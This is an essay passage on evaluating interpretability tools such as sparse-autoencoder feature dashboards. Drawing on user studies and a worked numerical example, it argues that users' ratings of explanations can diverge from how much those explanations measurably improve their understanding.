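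Comparing teams with different access solves this only if the dashboard is the one difference between them. If one team has the features, the training data and the model's weights, and another can only send the model text, any of these could explain a difference in success. Teams also differ in skill, and each audit produces only one result per team, however many people are in it. Suppose researchers randomly give the dashboard to three of six otherwise equally equipped teams, and only those three find the fault. If the dashboard made no difference, there would still be a 1 in 20 chance of assigning it to exactly the three teams that succeed, so even this perfect result would be only moderately strong evidence.

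Planting several faults would provide more evidence from the same people. Each team could audit a series of models, half with the dashboard and half with only the data and the running model. Some models should have no planted fault, because an auditor browsing thousands of features can nearly always find one that looks suspicious, and a method that flags every model is useless. The faults should also vary in kind. A rule about a single airline may well show up as one clear feature, while a preference for flattering large advertisers could be spread over hundreds of features, none of which would look odd on a dashboard.

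## Why perceived and measured helpfulness differ

An audit team that has spent three days with an SAE dashboard will usually have an opinion about whether it helped. Researchers who treat such opinions as evidence of understanding reason roughly like this:

1. People who used the view say that it helped them understand the model.
2. People can tell whether they have understood a model.
3. Therefore, the view improved their understanding.

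The first premise is less certain than it seems, because "it helped" can also mean that the page was easy to read or that the model's answer seemed right. The second is a psychological claim that experiments can test. Even if both are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A participant may understand the model well because of what she already knew, and if she has never done the task without the visualisation, she can't separate the effect of that knowledge from the visualisation's effect when she rates it.

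### Ratings and predictions from the same people

Hase and Bansal collected both ratings and predictions from 32 undergraduates. One classifier in the study labels excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. The other decides from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each test used one of five kinds of explanation:

- LIME lists up to five words, or columns of the record, with a weight for each.
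- Anchor gives a rule, for example that reviews containing "bittersweet" nearly always come out positive.
- Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits that reverses the prediction.
- Prototype shows the known example that is most similar to the input inside the network.
- Composite combines the other four.

Participants predicted the model's answers with and without explanations. They also rated the explanations from 1 to 7 on whether they showed why the system "thought what it did". The table gives the average rating and the change in their accuracy, combining forward and counterfactual tests.

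| Explanation | Reviews: rating | Reviews: change | Income: rating | Income: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 | +1.0 | 5.36 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | 3.86 | +1.7 | 4.99 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | 4.45 | +3.7 | 4.20 | +1.7 |
| Decision Boundary | 3.85 | −1.9 | 4.61 | +5.3 |
| Composite | 4.47 | +3.8 | 5.10 | +0.3 |

Only the gain from LIME on income records was statistically significant (±8.8 points). When Hase and Bansal grouped the same answers by type of test instead, the only significant gain was from Prototype in counterfactual simulation, at 9.5 points (±8.6). Each grouping involves ten comparisons, so even if no explanation worked, the chance of at least one looking significant would probably be about 40 per cent.

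Composite had the second-highest rating for both kinds of data but barely changed accuracy on income records. LIME had the highest rating for both. It raised accuracy on reviews by only one point, but it had the largest gain of any method on income records. Across the five methods, the average ratings and accuracy gains in the table have a correlation of about 0.5 for each kind of data. That is weak evidence with so few methods and such wide margins of error, but it doesn't suggest that people prefer the less helpful explanations.

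Hase and Bansal also compared ratings with individual answers in the counterfactual test. Raising the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in the chance of a correct prediction of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for income records. These results are compatible with no relationship or a fairly strong one, since a difference of 5 points per step would add up to about 30 points over the six steps from the lowest rating to the highest. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that they have not ruled out an association. Their analysis also uses correct answers, not gains, so it counts a participant who would have been right anyway as a success.

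One example from the study suggests how people can rate an explanation highly and still fail to predict the model's output, without misjudging their own understanding. The model classified the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor attributed this to the word "bittersweet". The edited review replaced that word with "teary" and changed two others, and the model classified it as negative. Anchor's rule doesn't cover reviews without "bittersweet", so a participant could reasonably rate it highly for explaining the first classification and still have no idea what the second would be. After seeing explanations of various kinds, people got only 7 of 13 predictions right on this item.

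Half of this study is about language, but none of it is about neurons or SAE features. Prototype uses the network's internal vectors to find a similar example but doesn't show what any part of those vectors represents.

### Preferring the explanation that catches fewer errors

Even if an explanation helps people predict a model's output, it may not help them make a real decision. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared prediction and decision tasks using photographs of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on a plate, and was right three times in four. It explained each answer with either four photographs of similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

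In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. This is a proxy task because nobody needs an AI in order to predict its decisions. In another experiment, people judged the fat content themselves with the AI's advice, and 65 of them saw both kinds of explanation.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
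| Predicting the AI: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Own decision: preferred this explanation | 37% | 63% |
| Own decision: found it more helpful | 32% | 68% |
| Own decision: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Own decision: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

When people made their own decisions, most preferred the list, although it left them much worse at rejecting bad advice. Anyone who used the ratings to decide which explanation would help people catch the AI's errors would therefore have picked the wrong one. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two explanations, and with both it was close to the 75 per cent that a person would score by always accepting the advice.

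Ratings matched accuracy better on the broader question of whether explanations help. People who saw explanations rated the AI as more helpful than did a separate group who saw only its advice (3.78 against 3.26 out of 5), and they were also more accurate (74 against 68 per cent).

The preference also reversed between the two tasks. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort is the reason. People who had to study the explanations to predict the AI's decisions preferred the less demanding kind, while people making their own decisions could skim or ignore them. If so, ratings from participants told to explore a dashboard may not reliably predict what a busy auditor would think of it. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments didn't involve language or the inside of a model.

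### Confident data scientists

Professionals might be better judges of their own understanding. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicts income from census records. Six used charts of a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each column of the data. The other five used SHAP, which divides the credit for each prediction among the columns.

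The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10 per cent of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions spike at that age. Four of the 11 participants questioned the spike. One participant wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants noticed 2.5 of six problems, even though any mention of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. They still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

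In a follow-up survey of 197 people with experience of machine learning, about half saw charts with the column names rearranged so that the least important columns appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others did, but they were about as confident in the explanations and as willing to deploy the model. Depending on the chart, only 2 to 6 per cent could accurately describe what its score axis measured, and about half did not understand it at all.

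The same survey has the best evidence for the second premise. People's confidence that they understood the charts correlated at 0.49 with their accuracy on four multiple-choice questions. But a typical question asked which column was third most important, which people can answer by reading down a list of bars without knowing what the lengths mean. The correlation therefore shows that people could partly tell whether they were reading the charts correctly, but not that they could tell whether they understood the model.

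Kaur and colleagues used tables of data, not text. The curves in the additive model are real parts of its computation, but each belongs to a named column, such as age. A person looking at an SAE feature also has to work out what it represents, and can be wrongly confident about that too.

### Explanations written by language models

Recent studies that measure both opinions and performance mostly concern explanations in prose. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* gave 28 people a counterfactual simulation test on GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. When participants saw the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. With 700 predictions in each phase, the margin of error on that 2-point gain is about 5 points, or more if each person's answers tend to be similar. The paper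 concludes that explanations help people anticipate the model, but the human results are too weak to support this.

Some explanations led people to change a correct prediction to a wrong one. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. The comparison was relevant and believable, but it did not determine the model's next answer.

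Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied a different task, in which people judged whether a model's answer was correct. They gave high-school graduates hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with answers from DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. The participants were in five groups of 25. Each person judged eight answers and said whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer.

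| Explanation | Responses rating it helpful | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.8% |
| R1's reasoning trace | 56.5% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 83.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 60.4% |

The trace, the text R1 produced before answering, had the lowest rating but tied for the highest accuracy. With about 200 judgements per group, the margin of error on a difference in accuracy is roughly 10 points, so the accuracy ranking in the last column could easily be due to chance. The ratings differ far more than that, so a study that collected only ratings would find a clear winner, even though the measured benefits are too similar to rank.

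A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments for R1's answers after R1 had answered, so they could not have been a record of R1's process. Yet people found these arguments the most helpful for understanding how R1 reached its answers.

Ratings in this study seem partly to reflect agreement. People accepted R1's answer 87 per cent of the time when they called its trace helpful and 36 per cent when they did not. Palod and colleagues can't tell from this whether a convincing trace made people accept the answer or whether people who already believed the answer rated the trace more generously. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) compared answers with and without explanations. Explanations raised people's accuracy from 67.2 to 78.2 per cent when the model was right, but lowered it when the model was wrong. They also generally made people more confident and improved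 their opinion of the response.

There is much less evidence about visualisations of a language model's internals. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* collected both ratings and comprehension scores. Students rated an attribution heatmap lowest for ease of use, but the study doesn't show whether people understood the pages they liked better than the others. A limited search found no study that compares people's ratings of an SAE feature page with how much the page improved their predictions.

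### Four possible causes

A coherent story may feel like knowledge. Psychologists call a related effect the illusion of explanatory depth. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts Rozenblit and Keil's finding that people feel they know how a bicycle or a zip works until they have to explain it in detail. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, one data scientist approved of a model's prediction that widowed people earn more, because they are more likely to inherit. That explanation is plausible, but it would have been just as easy to invent one for the opposite pattern.

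Two experiments with language models fit this explanation. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people answered questions about which steps in a model's reasoning text depended on which others, and most scored only just above chance. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The second result is more direct evidence of a gap, although longer explanations may impress people for reasons unrelated to coherence.

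Another likely cause is that selected examples look cleaner than typical ones. Elhage and colleagues came to distrust their own ratings of SoLU neurons partly because the raters had seen only strong activations. We found no experiment on this topic that varies the selection of examples and measures both ratings and predictions. The nearest is *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), which tested several formats for explaining a machine-learning model. People understood the stated information well in the formats they found easiest, but they misread what those explanations left unspecified. A page of top examples is similar because it shows strong activations clearly but leaves out the rest.

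Familiar formats may also feel easier. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), people who judged explanations of a fake-review detector rated ordinary sentences above highlighted words on all six qualities in the questionnaire. Familiarity may explain this, but sentences can also contain information that highlighting cannot. The questionnaire also didn't separate the six qualities well, so a high score for "understandability" may partly reflect general satisfaction. A tool's reputation can also make it seem more helpful. One participant in the study by Kaur and colleagues trusted SHAP because it was publicly available and "must be doing something right".

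The best-supported cause of the difference is a lack of feedback. Without it, a person who labels a feature "basketball" never learns that the feature also responds to a cricket scorecard. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes an experiment in which having to apply their understanding of an AI system consistently lowered people's estimates of how well they understood it. In the image tests by Borowski and colleagues, which gave feedback after every question, confidence and accuracy both favoured photographs, but nobody ran those tests without feedback.

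Telling people what an explanation does not cover may also make a good view less popular. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) tested messages that do this and concludes that they may make the explanation's gaps more noticeable. A feature page that includes weak activations and near misses could get lower ratings for the same reason.

The strength of these effects probably depends on the viewer. According to another survey, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), novices gain less from explanations than experts do and are more prone to illusory satisfaction. In the study by Kaur and colleagues, people with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and had less confidence in the explanations and models.

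### A worked example

Suppose 120 people predict which new texts activate the invented sports-statistics feature. Half use View A, a short label with 20 top examples, and half use View B, which shows examples from the whole activation range and several near misses. Everyone scores 62 per cent before seeing a view. Each row below represents 20 people who gave the same rating out of 7.

| View | Rating | Accuracy with the view | Measured helpfulness |
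|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 63% | 1 point |
| A | 6 | 65% | 3 points |
| A | 7 | 67% | 5 points |
| B | 3 | 72% | 10 points |
| B | 4 | 74% | 12 points |
| B | 5 | 76% | 14 points |

View A has an average rating of 6 and an average gain of 3 points, while View B has an average rating of 4 and an average gain of 12. Researchers who collected only ratings would recommend View A, although its users learned a quarter as much as View B's users.

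Within each view in this example, however, ratings correlate perfectly with accuracy, which rises two points for every extra point on the rating scale. A researcher who checked the ratings for View A alone would conclude that people judge their own understanding very well. Across all six groups, the correlation is −0.51, because the near misses in View B made everyone who saw them less satisfied. Evidence that ratings track understanding among users of one view therefore doesn't justify using ratings to compare two views.

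Ratings can also fail to show a difference, rather than reverse it. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared actionable explanations with placebic ones, which look like explanations but contain nothing useful. The actionable explanations improved people's scores, but surveys alone might have suggested that neither kind was better than no explanation.

### What ratings are good for

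Ratings still measure some things that accuracy does not. A view only helps people who open it, and how tiring or confusing they find it affects whether they will. A rough formula is

average benefit = measured helpfulness × share of tasks on which people use the view

If people use View A on 90 per cent of tasks and View B on 20 per cent, the average benefits are 2.7 and 2.4 points, so View A helps slightly more overall despite being less informative. Five medical experts gave attention highlighting low marks, which is a reasonable warning that doctors would switch it off. Records of actual use would be better evidence, but collecting them requires a finished product and time.

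Comments and ratings also take little effort to collect and can suggest hypotheses. Kerrigan and colleagues chose an open-ended study of their SAE dashboard so that participants could follow their own strategies. A scored task would probably not have revealed that users wanted to read whole articles, because the researchers would have had to anticipate that problem when designing the task.

A narrow prediction test can also miss real insight. Suppose an editor learns from a dashboard that the news sorter relies on reporters' names. If every test article comes from a reporter who only writes about sport, she may predict the sorter's output no better than before, even though she has found a serious fault. She is right that the dashboard helped, and the accuracy score is misleading. A researcher could confirm her claim by swapping the names and asking her to predict again, but might never think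 to do this without her report.

People sometimes give higher ratings to explanations that are also better in other ways. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) found that people preferred reasoning texts that carried over better to other models, although the comparison covers only four combinations of models. Buçinca and colleagues recommend using subjective measures to complement performance measures, which is sensible for feature dashboards too. A low rating is a reason to ask users what went wrong, but the worked example shows why designers shouldn't discard a view for its low rating before measuring what people learn from it.
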